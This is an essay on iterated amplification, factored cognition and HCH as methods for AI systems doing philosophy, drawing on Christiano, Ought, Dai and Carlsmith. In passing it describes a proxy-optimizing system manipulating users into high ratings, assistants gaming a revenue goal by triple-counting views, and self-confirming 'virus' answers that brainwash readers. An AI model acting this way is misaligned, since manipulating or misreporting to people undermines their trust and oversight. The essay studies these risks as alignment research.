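# Amplification and factored cognition as ways of doing philosophy

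## How a question is split up and why philosophy is a hard test

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems on questions that no single person can answer well, or even grade the answers to. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, developed it in the late 2010s. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, passes those to assistants and combines their answers. A machine-learning model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the person uses that model as the assistant for harder questions. The proposal is based on a more general idea called factored cognition, which is that a group can do a complicated piece of thinking as many small pieces, even if each member sees almost nothing beyond their own piece.

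Most of the examples in the literature are practical, such as judging a policy or securing a computer network. But Christiano meant the method for questions that have no answer key, and philosophy has many of those. No known experiment has tested whether many people (or imitations of people), each seeing only a small part of a philosophical question, can together reflect on it carefully. The evidence comes from related work on programming puzzles, film reviews and mathematics, some of which applies to philosophy much better than the rest.

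### Amplification and distillation

Training a model requires a signal of how well it is doing. For Go, a program can supply that signal, and for driving, a person can watch and judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither method works. For example, nobody can judge whether an economic policy is right, except perhaps by waiting years to see what happens. For such tasks, people usually use a measurable proxy, such as how satisfied users say they are, but a system that optimizes hard for the proxy may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

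Their alternative starts with a person, H, and a model, X, which at the outset answers at random. One round goes like this:

1. H receives a question and thinks of a subquestion that would help with it. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H reads the answer, asks another, and after a fixed number of subquestions writes an answer to the original question.
2. H does this for many questions, which leaves a stock of pairs: each question with the answer that H and the copies of X reached together.
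3. The researchers train X on those pairs, so that it learns to give the same answers straight off, with no subquestions.
4. The improved X replaces the old one as H's assistant, and the round begins again.

The first step is amplification and the third is distillation. (To spare H's time, Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model to imitate H's part, so that H only had to supply examples of splitting and combining.)

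In the first round, X produces gibberish, so H ignores it and answers alone. X learns the simplest of these answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into simple ones that X can handle. X learns those answers too, and the process repeats, with X always trained on answers slightly better than its own. If all goes well, X ends up approximating what an enormous team of copies of H would have answered.

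A thought experiment from Ought, a non-profit that set out to test these ideas, shows how enormous the amount of work can be. Ought's project page *Factored Cognition* describes a person who has fifteen minutes at a computer with 100 assistants, each a much faster copy of that person who also gets fifteen minutes of subjective time. The assistants add 25 hours of work. If each assistant also has 100 assistants, and each of those has 100 more, over a million copies take part, and their combined time is about 126 working years. But nobody in the team has thought about anything for longer than fifteen minutes, and most of the disagreement about the method is over whether that matters.

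The main reason for using such short pieces is that people can collect them. Researchers can record what a person does with a narrow question over ten minutes, do so thousands of times, and train a model to imitate it. They can't collect nearly as many examples of one person thinking for ten years, and much of that thought is never written down. Ought called recording explicit steps in narrow contexts the only concrete way it knew to turn deliberation into training data.

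*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's scheme, also gives a safety motive. A model trained to imitate people is safer because it stays within the range of what people do, but this also limits its ability. Training a model to maximize a measured outcome can make it more capable than people, but risks optimizing for the wrong thing. Amplification is an attempt to exceed the limits of human ability while still training models by imitation.

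Cotra compared the loop to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that uses a neural network to guide its search, finds better moves than the network would pick alone, and then trains the network on those moves. Amplification is similar, but it has no outside score like the one the rules of Go provide. Christiano and colleagues write that what counts as a good answer is only implicit in how H decides to combine the subanswers. So if H combines them badly, nothing else in the loop will correct the mistake.

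Their own experiments replaced H with a hand-written program that split up the questions, and used five toy problems from computer science. In one, the model was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item ends up after many shuffles. To find its place after 40 shuffles, the program asked where it would be after 20, then where 20 more would take an item starting there. X learned all five tasks nearly as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. Training X took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program per task, while ordinary training took tens of millions of worked examples.

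This is good evidence that the alternation can be stable, at least when the questions are split flawlessly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that it doesn't show whether people can split up interesting questions. In the shuffling problem, every subquestion has one right answer and an exact rule combines the answers.

### Two designs for a transit system

For a messier case, the same paper's appendix works through a comparison of two designs for a city's public transport. A model could imitate human judgments of such designs, but those may be poor. It could learn from how transit systems actually turn out, but each new data point takes ten years to arrive. So H asks subquestions, and whoever receives them asks more. Slightly shortened, the top two levels look like this:

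- Which design is more useful?
  - Which particular needs does each serve well or badly?
  - How many people could each carry, and how many would use it?
  - How fast and how reliable would each be?
- Which design costs more in total?
  - What are the costs other than money?
  - How do the construction costs compare?
  - How do the maintenance costs compare over time?
  - How should immediate costs weigh against distant ones?
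- What risks or problems does each design carry?

Much of this is ordinary research. Someone who has never heard of the second design can find out what comparable tunnels cost. Suppose the research shows that the first design carries more commuters for less money, while the second reaches outlying districts where few people own a car. H can't determine which is better from further facts about tunnels. H has to decide how to weigh saving a few people a long journey against saving many people a short one, and how much risk of failure the city should accept. Christiano and colleagues said that combining the answers requires value judgments, and hoped that X would learn to make these along with the rest.

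Value judgments also come up at lower levels. Under the question about distant costs, the appendix lists three subquestions: estimate interest rates, estimate the returns on other uses of the money, and "evaluate our intrinsic time preferences". A clerk could look up the first two. The third is about whether a benefit matters less simply because it comes later, which philosophers and economists have argued about for roughly a century. It sits three levels down in a question about trains, and the copy who receives it has the same few minutes as the copy looking up interest rates. Similarly, under usefulness, a copy must identify the "most important considerations" for each group of riders, and by the time such judgments reach H, they may look like factual findings.

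Christiano and colleagues don't require the split to be efficient, and the subanswers only have to help a little: if ten copies working together do ten per cent better than one, X still has something to learn from. This condition is lenient for transit planning, but it hides a difficulty in philosophy, because somebody must be able to tell that the answer got better.

### Generating an answer and evaluating one

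Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) distinguishes two forms of factored cognition. In factored generation, people split up a task to produce an answer, such as a list of all the nouns in a sentence. In factored evaluation, somebody else has already produced the answers, and people split up the work of judging them, such as deciding whether "dog" or "cat" is a better answer to the question about nouns.

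Ought began by generating answers and moved to evaluating them in March 2019. One reason was that experts or trained models can often give good answers already, so there is no point in rebuilding those answers from tiny parts. Another was that generating anything interesting took extremely large trees of subquestions. Evaluation also produces a measure of answer quality that a model can train on. And checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku puzzle. Ought later had judges assess arguments about film reviews, with each judge seeing only one step.

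Both forms depend on subtasks being self-contained, meaning that someone can solve them without knowing the wider task. If the task is a hard physics problem, a self-contained subtask might be an integral that someone can solve without knowing that physics is involved. In most human teamwork, people do know the wider task, as engineers who design a car's brakes know that they are working on a car.

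Philosophical subquestions are often awkward to detach in this way. For example, the answer to "Is a person responsible only for what they control?" depends on what "control" has to mean in the argument the question came from, and a copy who receives only the question will supply their own meaning. H can add a definition and a note on why it matters, but each addition brings back some of the context that the method was supposed to do without. How much context a philosophical step needs is an empirical question, and the amount probably varies a great deal between arguments.

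### What makes philosophy hard to split

Cotra listed conditions that the scheme must meet. One is that people above some threshold of general ability can eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could, given similarly able assistants and unlimited memory and time. At least some human experts must also be above that threshold. This is a very strong assumption, and philosophy is a good place to look for problems with it.

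Philosophy is a hard test partly because it has no answer key. The transit planner can wait ten years and see how the plan turned out, but no amount of waiting shows whether a theory of personal identity was correct. An experimenter who ran a philosophical question through the procedure would therefore have nothing to score the result against. Christiano responded by defining the standard in terms of the process itself, through HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an idealised tree of a person consulting perfect copies of themselves. Philosophy also can't simply be left to humans. Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, expects AI systems to meet philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them.

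An agreed method can be a fair substitute for an answer key, as it is in mathematics. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written at length about metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it succeed), describes philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no established method. Dai contrasts this with mathematics, where a proof can settle a dispute, perhaps after another round or two of finding and repairing mistakes. In philosophy every argument invites a counterargument, and there may be no fixed number of rounds that would settle every problem.

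That is awkward for a procedure with a fixed number of subquestions and a limited depth. If Dai is right, then for some questions one more round would overturn the answer, whatever depth is chosen. A defender can reply that human philosophers also have to stop eventually, and that the tree only has to do as well as they do. I think this reply is fair but incomplete, because it needs some way of comparing the point where the tree stops with the point where philosophers do.

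Philosophers also work backwards from conclusions to premises. Someone who holds that the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness may notice that this would let a surgeon kill one patient for organs to save five. Many people who see this give up or amend the principle, though they found nothing wrong with any step of the argument. A judge who sees only one step at a time, as in Ought's (2020) film-review experiment, cannot react this way, because the problem appears only in the conclusion.

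Amplification does let H reconsider a principle in light of where it leads, because H reads each subanswer before asking the next question. But an independent copy answers each subquestion, and copies elsewhere in the tree that relied on the principle don't learn of H's doubts unless someone asks them again. Dai likened philosophy to a computer that can overwrite its own output. Such a computer may eventually settle on the right answer, but an observer can't tell when it has.

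Some writers think this makes philosophy sound too special. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) describes the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy is a non-natural science, like mathematics or computer science. If he is right, success at splitting up mathematical problems should be better evidence for splitting up philosophical ones than Dai's contrast suggests. But even if philosophy is the same kind of science as mathematics, it has nothing like a proof that a stranger can check line by line.

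Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives two other reasons for optimism. Philosophy needs no laboratory, so it could go quickly, and a machine could plausibly mimic whatever enables humans to know philosophical things. Both reasons support machine philosophy in general more than they support splitting questions up. If a model mimicked a philosopher who holds a whole problem in mind for years, it wouldn't need a tree of people who each have fifteen minutes.

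## Christiano's proposal to define considered judgment by a tree of copies

In HCH, a person has a question-answering machine. Given a question, the machine returns exactly the answer the person would give if they had such a machine to consult. The imitated person has the machine too, so they can consult an imitation of themselves, who can consult another, and so on without end. Christiano published this definition in January 2016 and again in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), where the person is named Hugh.

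Christiano offered HCH as a precise statement of "a human's enlightened judgment" about a question. He wrote, "It's got plenty of problems, but for now I don't know anything better." In another version of *Humans consulting HCH*, on the website Arbital, he called it "a pretty problematic model" that so far had few competitors.

Richard Kennaway, commenting on the post, pointed out that if Hugh responds to a question by passing it to the machine, which only says what Hugh would say, the imitation of Hugh will pass it on as well, and nobody will ever answer it. Another reader, Vaniver, agreed that this strategy fails, but described one that works. Hugh answers any question that is easy enough and splits up the others. For example, Hugh might see how to prove a mathematical conjecture given three lemmas, and ask the machine for each one separately. The copy who gets the first lemma may need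 three smaller ones. Eventually some copy can prove a lemma outright, and the copies pass the proofs back up the tree.

Kennaway still wondered what anyone gains if Hugh only gets the answer he would have reached unaided, but faster. That would be enough for Christiano's purpose, because nobody can spend a million years on a question, and the answer Hugh would reach in that time would be very useful. The dispute is over whether the tree would give that answer.

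### Where the definition came from

Christiano had been working on such definitions since at least *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means giving a machine a goal by describing a process that would work the goal out, without stating the goal itself. Christiano didn't think his version adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but he did think it was the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that a machine could pursue it without obviously terrible consequences. In *Indirect decision theory*, also on Arbital, he suggested defining the value of a possible world as how good he would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection".

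An earlier essay than the HCH post, Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, describes such a process. A person gets a question and a few days to answer it. They can reason, run experiments and talk to friends, and they also have an oracle, J, which answers any question at once. Write R^J for the function that gives the person's own final answer to each question when they have J to consult. R^J should be at least as good as J, since the person can always ask J and then think further. If the two are the same,

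J = R^J,

then a few more days of reflection change nothing. Christiano called a J with this property the person's considered judgment, and described the person as having reached a reflective equilibrium. (Philosophers use that term for the point at which someone's general principles and their judgments about particular cases have stopped conflicting.)

Such a J may not exist if its answers must be definite. Suppose the person asks J for a yes or a no and then always says the opposite. No definite answer from J can match the person's. But if J says "yes" at random half the time, the person also says "yes" half the time, so their probabilities match. J must therefore be allowed to answer with probabilities. Christiano also limited questions and answers to files of one gigabyte, which makes their number finite. Under these conditions, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one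 J satisfies the equation, though there may be more than one.

The process works most clearly in chess. To find out whether White can win from some position, the person asks J about each position that White could reach in one move. If J is right about those, the person will be right about the original position. The person can recognize checkmate without help, so correct answers spread back from the end of the game to the opening. Christiano acknowledged that most questions don't break down so neatly. But he thought that considering every intermediate question would be very powerful even for a messy problem such as how best to get to the moon, partly because the person could also ask J which methods to use and what they had overlooked.

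### Versions that a machine could run

Nobody can build a perfect imitation of a person. The 2016 post therefore defines three versions that engineers could actually build from existing kinds of system:

- HCHᴾ is a predictor's version. An algorithm P predicts what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- max-HCHᴬ is a reward-maximizing version. An algorithm A, which learns by trial and error from a score, looks for the answer that a person would rate most highly after consulting max-HCHᴬ.
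- HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ is a market version. Traders bet on what a person would say after consulting the market's own estimates.

In each version the person consults the real, imperfect system, so researchers can observe what the person says and train on it. P could try to predict the ideal tree directly. Christiano expected this to produce better predictions, but it would be harder to implement. Likewise, an algorithm that maximized the ideal tree's ratings would probably act better than max-HCHᴬ, but nobody can supply those ratings as feedback.

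None of the three can be more capable than the underlying algorithm or traders. Christiano guessed that the reward-maximizing version could probably match the algorithm and the other two probably couldn't. He also saw a tension between ability and faithfulness. A person who is guarded about what they ask and believe will get less out of the system, but the result is more likely to reflect their interests.

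In the earlier essay on considered judgment, Christiano explains how a predictor might learn its part. In 99 per cent of cases the machine predicts the person's answer, and in the rest the person does the work with the machine's help and a log records the result. Christiano first tried using random questions for this training, but noticed that it would fail. Nearly all random strings are gibberish, so a predictor could do well on them and still be wrong about every question anyone cares about. He fixed this by having the predictor also learn which questions actually come up, and training it on those. But as with amplification, nothing in this training would correct the person's own mistakes.

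In the original tree, a copy receives a question and sends back an answer. Christiano later proposed a version called strong HCH. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains that its messages may contain pointers, which are labels for material that the recipient can open or pass on unread. This lets one person work with a book that is too long to read in the time they have. A pointer can also refer to another copy, so that H can ask that copy a follow-up question. Someone who gets a puzzling answer about moral responsibility can then ask the copy who wrote it what they meant by "control", which they can't do in the original tree.

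Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, also gives the copies a shared memory that all of them can write to. Ought was wary of letting a change in one part of the tree affect work in distant parts, because that would make it less clear what each copy should be trying to do. Zhu noted that most people use "HCH" for the plain version, while Christiano had come to use it for the strong one.

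### The argument for the tree

The case for treating HCH's answer as H's considered judgment rests on four premises, which Christiano and Zhu defended in various places:

1. The standard for a good answer is H's own judgment, as it would be after enough good reflection.
2. More thinking of the kind that H already does brings H closer to that standard.
3. Copies of H can divide this thinking among themselves without losing anything essential.
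4. The copies stay faithful to H, and so does the tree as a whole.

More thinking doesn't help everybody. Christiano gave the example of a four-year-old asked about political economy, whose considered judgment would probably be no better than their first reaction. A smarter being might see adults the same way. He thought there was a good chance adults have crossed a threshold, because they know to ask things like "How should I approach this question?" and a few days is long enough to use the answer. If there is no such threshold, he expected adults to go wrong too, though their considered judgment would probably still be much wiser than they are.

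Zhu tried to make the threshold plausible with a calculation about Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180, who knows only arithmetic, could prove the theorem in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ makes progress 100 times slower. An IQ of 120 is three such drops below 180, so a person with that IQ would need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. These rates are guesses, and the calculation assumes that a slower thinker eventually succeeds, which is the point in dispute. The assumption is easier to accept in mathematics than in philosophy, where someone might build on an early mistake for most of the two billion years.

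To show that copies can share the work, Zhu imagined one H making partial progress and handing it to another H, who makes a little more. A long enough chain can imitate one person thinking for a very long time. Trees of such chains can imitate teams, then companies, then all the mental work done in the American economy. This is a reasonable argument as long as partial progress fits into a message. In a real company, though, the staff bring years of experience to each memo, while a copy of H starts every task with only what H knew at the beginning. (Christiano later formulated a condition, ascription universality, for when a group of reasoners can know everything that a given computation knows.)

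Even if each copy imitates H perfectly, the tree as a whole could still go wrong. In Zhu's example, an operator wants more revenue for YouTube. One group of assistants suggests increasing views, and another group, unaware of the purpose, does so by counting every view three times. In a reply published in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who doubted the scheme, Christiano denied relying on the claim that a system made of aligned parts must itself be aligned. He planned to start with weak agents that aren't optimizing for anything harmful, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding harmful optimization, and repeat. But he hadn't shown that people can combine agents that way, and Zhu listed this as an open problem.

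A copy working on a philosophical question could make the same kind of mistake as the YouTube assistants. If asked to list the strongest objections to a theory of punishment, it might include objections to a slightly different theory. H could then reject the original theory for reasons that don't apply to it, even though every copy was trying to help.

### A billion days of thought

The most concrete discussion of what HCH could do is a short exchange in the comments on Christiano's post. A reader called cousin_it found the unlimited version hard to think about and proposed a limited one with ten levels, in which each person thinks for one day and can ask the level below ten questions. The reader then asked for the hardest problem that this tree could solve.

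There is one person at the top, ten below, a hundred below them, and so on down to a billion at the tenth level:

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000,000 = 1,111,111,111 person-days.

That is about three million person-years. Nine-tenths of the people are at the bottom, where they have nobody to ask. No person thinks for longer than a day, so any longer line of thought has to be passed along in messages. An idea from the bottom reaches the top only if nine messages in a row preserve it.

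Christiano guessed that this was roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", depending on the human, and at least if the copies could use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it objected that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked Christiano to describe a typical day at different levels of the tree. Christiano didn't answer in that thread.

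Such a day is hard to describe. Suppose the person at the top asks what mathematics would describe gravity, and gets back a report that would take a year's study to follow. With pointers, they can pass the report to a copy without reading it and ask whether it contains a mistake. But that copy doesn't know calculus either, and has to split the report among further copies. Perhaps each one checks a single line of algebra against a rule that came with it, as a clerk could. The tree's notes would then contain a theory that nobody in the tree understood.

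This might be good enough for physics, since astronomers can check the theory's prediction for Mercury's orbit against observations. Philosophy has no comparable check, so the top H has to judge the conclusion using only one day and ten answers. If the reasoning depends on concepts that take longer than a day to learn, H must either take the conclusion on trust or reject it without understanding it. So even if Christiano's guess about relativity is correct, we can infer little from it about what the same tree could do in philosophy.

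### Answers that confirm themselves

The unlimited tree also raises a logical problem, because the definition of HCH may fit more than one set of answers. For example, H might be unable to decide whether free will exists, ask the machine, and repeat its answer. If the machine answers "yes", H answers "yes", so the machine has imitated H correctly. The same is true if it answers "no". Both answers satisfy the definition, even though neither involved any thought about free will.

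In another comment, cousin_it suggested a more sinister possibility, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer to every question. HCH could also be irrationally convinced that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof. Either outcome would be stable. Christiano had described a similar case in his earlier essay, a "virus" V that leads its reader to answer the current question with V. He thought such an extreme outcome unlikely, partly because H can answer some questions directly and wouldn't respond to those with a complicated virus.

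Christiano conceded that, logically, a complete description of H doesn't determine what HCH would answer unless the queries are "well-founded", meaning that every chain of questions eventually ends. He wrote that if a bad solution exists, somebody has to rule it out, and that he wouldn't count on a method magically finding the right one.

A limit on depth makes the queries well-founded. In cousin_it's tree of ten levels, the people at the bottom answer alone, their answers determine what the people above them hear, and so on to the top. The indecisive H can no longer get an answer that no copy came up with. But the limit doesn't protect anyone from persuasion. If a copy at the bottom finds a convincing but wrong argument, the person above may believe it and pass it on.

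Searching through many answers makes this more likely, because the search may pick out whichever argument is most persuasive. Christiano saw this risk and hoped that enough scrutiny would catch every bad answer. Before opening an answer, H could ask whether reading it might lead to a mistake, or could run the same check in several ways. Christiano compared the problem to computing with unreliable parts, where a correction step helps only if it removes more errors than it introduces. A correction step can clearly do this for algebra, but in philosophy the corrector is another copy of H, who probably finds the same bad arguments convincing.

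Banning circular questions also does more harm in philosophy than in chess. What counts as good evidence depends partly on a theory of knowledge, and philosophers judge theories of knowledge partly by whether their implications about evidence are sensible. People reach a reflective equilibrium by going back and forth like this. Vaniver suggested that H could attach the whole chain of earlier questions to each new one, so that copies would notice when they were going in circles. That would help, but each copy would have to take in much more context.

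### Whether H should accept the answer

Whether H has any reason to adopt the tree's conclusions is a separate question from how capable the tree is. Adam Shimi's *Epistemology of HCH* helps separate these questions by describing three ways to read the idea. As a philosophical abstraction, HCH is an attempt to turn vague intuitions about enlightened judgment into a clean definition. As an intermediary alignment scheme, it is a rough plan for a machine, and researchers can study how closely they could approximate it and what that would require. As a model of computation, it resembles a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), and researchers can study which problems it could solve in principle.

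People have to justify HCH's authority over H only if they treat HCH as a philosophical abstraction. Research on HCH as an alignment scheme assumes that its answer is the one people want. Shimi counted Ought's film-review experiment as part of that research, so even a perfect result would show only that people can divide the work.

Shimi proposed testing the abstraction against intuitions, as scientists test a theory against data. One intuition is that an enlightened judgment shouldn't change without new information. HCH does well on that test, but so does the brainwashing answer, which never changes. Another is that an enlightened judgment about a question should answer that question. HCH might do this less reliably the better a person H is. If H is altruistic and the tree is powerful, H may think it wrong to use all that thought on someone's narrow query, and may reply with a cure for cancer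 instead. Shimi adapted this argument from one by Joe Collman about a related scheme in which AI systems debate in front of a human judge.

Shimi also compared HCH with coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that defines what someone truly wants as what they would want if they had all the facts, had time to consider every option, and could catch their own biases. That proposal describes a goal but not how to build a machine that would achieve it. HCH is much clearer about what to build, but its supporters have to argue that the result would have those good properties.

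Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* raises a difficulty for both. Carlsmith examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of that person would value, and asks which idealization should count. If the standard is what ten copies of you would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step, we need a reason not to use a hundred copies or a billion years instead. HCH has the same problem, since somebody has to choose how long each H thinks and, in any finite version, how deep the tree goes. If two settings lead to different moral conclusions, H needs a reason to prefer one of them, and asking HCH to choose would require first deciding which version of HCH to ask.

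It doesn't help much if the idealized self approves of the process that produced it. As Carlsmith points out, someone could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips, and you would then believe the brainwashing had shown you what matters. Christiano made a similar observation about societies in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP. After a society has gone down a bad path, he said, "you're sort of by construction now happy with where you are", and there is nobody outside to suggest trying again.

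Carlsmith responds by no longer looking for a final authority. He imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time, copy itself, and build a civilization devoted to working out what matters. At first he would be strongly inclined to defer to it, but he would trust the ghosts less as they became stranger and harder to understand. He treats them as advisers, so he decides how much weight to give their conclusions and is never obliged to accept them.

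In a comment under the essay, someone who is evidently Christiano (Carlsmith's reply mentions "your 2012 post") accepts much of this. The commenter agrees that idealization doesn't really work as a definition of what is good, but considers it a useful heuristic, especially for people too busy preventing catastrophe to work out directly what is good. They could pass the question to a slightly better-placed version of themselves, who could pass it to another slightly better-placed version, with each version approving the next. The commenter adds that even the early steps involve value judgments, because a person has conflicting desires and different idealizations may favour different ones.

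This claim is much weaker than the first premise requires. If idealization is only a heuristic, HCH's output is advice that H can reject. The claim also assumes that H can recognize a good step, and Dai's work on metaphilosophy raises the possibility that H would have to change while reflecting.

Carlsmith's objection is strongest for questions about value, because on the view he is examining there is no independent truth about value for the process to find. Some philosophers would say that whether people have free will, or whether numbers exist, has a right answer whatever anyone thinks after reflection. On those questions, H could treat the tree as an expert and trust it as far as its record justified. But H could check that record only on subjects like chess and physics, and would still have to decide how much success in those subjects is a reason to trust the tree about free will.

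## Wei Dai's model of philosophical reasoning and what a tree of copies leaves out

HCH gives H an enormous amount of help but never changes H. Every copy starts with the knowledge, habits and sense of what is plausible that H had when H was copied. Dai's account of philosophy suggests that this is a serious limitation. People who do philosophy for a long time end up thinking differently, and this change may be part of how they make progress.

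### Dai's three parts

*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* approaches philosophy through a problem in machine learning. A trained model given inputs unlike its training data usually keeps applying what it learned, with nearly random results. People sometimes do better because they notice that a question is strange and feel confused by it. Someone whose moral habits come from dealing with other people may not know what to say about insects, and may start asking what makes any creature matter. Dai thinks philosophy is what people fall back on in such cases. It may work on any problem, but it is very slow, so people have mostly used it to find faster methods. For example, philosophers worked on how science should proceed and left most individual scientific questions to scientists.

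Dai likened philosophy to Jürgen Schmidhuber's General Turing Machine, a computer that can revise its output. The machine may run forever, and it solves a problem if it edits its output a finite number of times and the last version is correct. For a problem whose answer is "no", its output could read "no" for a year, "yes" for the next thousand years and "no" ever after, and the machine would still have solved it.

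Dai asked what people should do if they had such a machine, didn't understand it, and had no other way to solve important problems. They could protect it and let it run. For philosophy, that might mean stopping technological progress while humanity thinks, or having AI systems take their goals from simulated humans in a safe virtual environment. They could also train a model to imitate the machine. But the machine may have internal states that the model isn't trained on, and people who don't understand the original can't tell whether the imitation will eventually reach the same answers.

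To show why imitation would be hard, Dai divided philosophical reasoning into three parts:

- **A:** proposing new ideas, arguments and counterarguments, some of which come to mind much more readily than others;
- **B:** evaluating the ideas and arguments that people have already proposed;
- **C:** updating a hidden state in response to past ideas and arguments, which changes how the person does A and B.

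One could train a model on B alone and then use a standard search algorithm to find the arguments the model rates highest. Dai thought this had some chance of working, but saw no reason to be confident that leaving out A and C wouldn't lead to disaster, especially in the long run. A and C are hard to put back because there are few examples of A to train on and nobody can observe C.

### What the copies keep

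Dai didn't apply this division to HCH. HCH keeps more than the search algorithm does, since every copy can propose ideas as well as judge them. A billion copies will also propose more ideas than one person would, but they all have H's habits of thought, so the extra copies mostly help find ideas that H had some chance of finding anyway.

The definition of knowledge helps show how much that matters. As a commenter on Dai's post pointed out, philosophers accepted for some 2,300 years that knowledge is justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier thought of counterexamples. In a case of this kind, someone reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Their belief is true and they have a good reason for it, but most people wouldn't say that they know the time. This is easy to see once somebody has pointed it out. Suppose a philosopher in 1950 had one chance in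 a million of thinking of it in a day's work on the question. A billion copies would then find it about a thousand times, but none would find it if the philosopher's training had made the idea unthinkable.

B survives only if H sees enough of the argument to judge it. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai used the example of a translator, who relies on knowledge they can't list, much of which they can use only when they see a whole sentence in context. Dai argued that the same is true of working out what someone means by a request and judging what would help them. An overseer who sees only small pieces will take words too literally and often miss ambiguities.

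Christiano had already accepted this loss. He proposed to keep breaking tasks down anyway, which in effect replaces H with "an impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries. He hoped the system could make up for it by learning from outside sources, such as books and human experts. Dai doubted that a tree of such overseers would then have any advantage over ordinary machine learning. Learning from experts also brings back the original problem, because long exchanges could corrupt the expert and short ones would miss what the expert knows.

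Dai was writing about a version of the scheme that keeps messages short for security. If each copy has a full day and can read long documents, the scheme should preserve nearly all of H's judgment of a ten-page argument about free will. It is less likely to preserve H's judgment of a philosophical system that readers need months to get used to.

C has the worst prospects. A copy can change its mind during its day, and someone who spends eight hours on the ethics of consent may well come to see familiar examples differently. But whoever gets the next question starts again as H was in the morning, and the first copy can pass on only what it wrote down. Conclusions and warnings about tempting mistakes are easy to write down, but a changed sense of what is plausible is much harder to pass on, because the copy has to persuade, in writing, someone who doesn't have it yet.

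Dai's own history, told in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), is a good example. Dai took up the philosophy of science at about 15, probability theory at 20, decision theory at 25 and metaphilosophy at 35, led to each new subject by unanswered questions in the last. Probability theory had seemed an elegant solution to the philosophy of science, but it couldn't resolve puzzles about copying and forgetting, so Dai looked for clues in decision theory. In an HCH tree made from Dai at 20, a copy that thought of trying decision theory could recommend it to the others. But they would still have a 20-year-old's hopes for probability theory, and no experience of those hopes failing. The message could include a list of failed attempts, which might or might not be enough. Dai estimates that roughly 90 to 99 per cent of the people who shared the interest at each step didn't go on to the next,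 so even people with similar interests often didn't find the next question compelling.

Joe Collman has made a related point about HCH. He thought HCH might well do something useful and should avoid some of the problems of real bureaucracies, because the copies share all their unselfish values and could adopt whatever form of organisation works best. But he considered long reflection one of the tasks it suits least, unless each H has much more than a day. (The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity would spend perhaps thousands or millions of years on philosophical questions before doing anything irreversible.) His reason was that the people involved would seem to have to change significantly along the way. Organising the copies better wouldn't help with that, since each new copy would still start from the same place.

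There are several possible repairs:

- **Longer turns.** Each copy could have a year. But researchers can't collect many recordings of people thinking for that long.
- **An updated H.** In iterated amplification H is a real person, who could read the group's conclusions, live with them for some months and then supply new examples for training. This would bring C back, but only at the speed of an ordinary human life, so a thousand years of change would take a thousand years.
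- **Continuous minds.** One of Dai's acquaintances expects an early, well-behaved AI to make it possible to run human minds on computers, and then to defer to those minds on philosophy. Unlike copies in HCH, they could remember what they had thought and go on developing. Building them would be a much larger project than training a model on recorded answers.
- **Explicit methods.** A commenter on Dai's 2019 post imagined philosophers making progress on many problems and then noticing a few "generators", such as ways of translating a problem into a standard form, that account for most of the solutions. People could write such methods down and send them to every copy.

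How well the last repair works depends on what C mostly consists of. HCH loses little if philosophers improve mainly by collecting techniques they could explain to a colleague, but far more if they improve by developing a feel for which arguments lack substance.

### How good H has to be at the start

If the copies can't grow much, a lot depends on who H is. Alex Zhu, who wrote an FAQ explaining Christiano's research agenda, has asked which living people could safely become a quadrillion times more powerful, through some mixture of faster thinking, greater intelligence and more resources. Zhu's main worry was that the person would fall into an "epistemic pit", a wrong conclusion that takes a huge or even infinite time to give up. Zhu thought that if any religious leader gained this much power, the whole world would probably stay religious forever.

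Zhu used the term "metaphilosophical competence" for the ability to avoid such pits and, in the meantime, to avoid irreversible mistakes. Zhu guessed, without much confidence, that fewer than 100 people had enough of it to make catastrophe less likely than not. One critic found this far too pessimistic, arguing that more than one person in a hundred would simply let the world go on deliberating as it does today and would avoid obvious disasters such as nuclear war.

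Zhu also considered an easier standard: a person might need only enough competence to use their new abilities to become more competent before doing anything else. Zhu wasn't sure this made sense, because someone in a dangerous world might have to act before they had finished improving.

HCH is safer than Zhu's thought experiment in one way, because it gives H no power over anyone and only returns an answer, which people can ignore. But Zhu suspected that humanity as a whole has stayed out of permanent pits because no single ideology has dominated the world, and every copy in HCH has H's ideology. H can ask some copies to argue the other side, but how well they do it, and how seriously the other copies take them, depends on how open-minded H was to begin with.

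### Checking models of philosophy against each other

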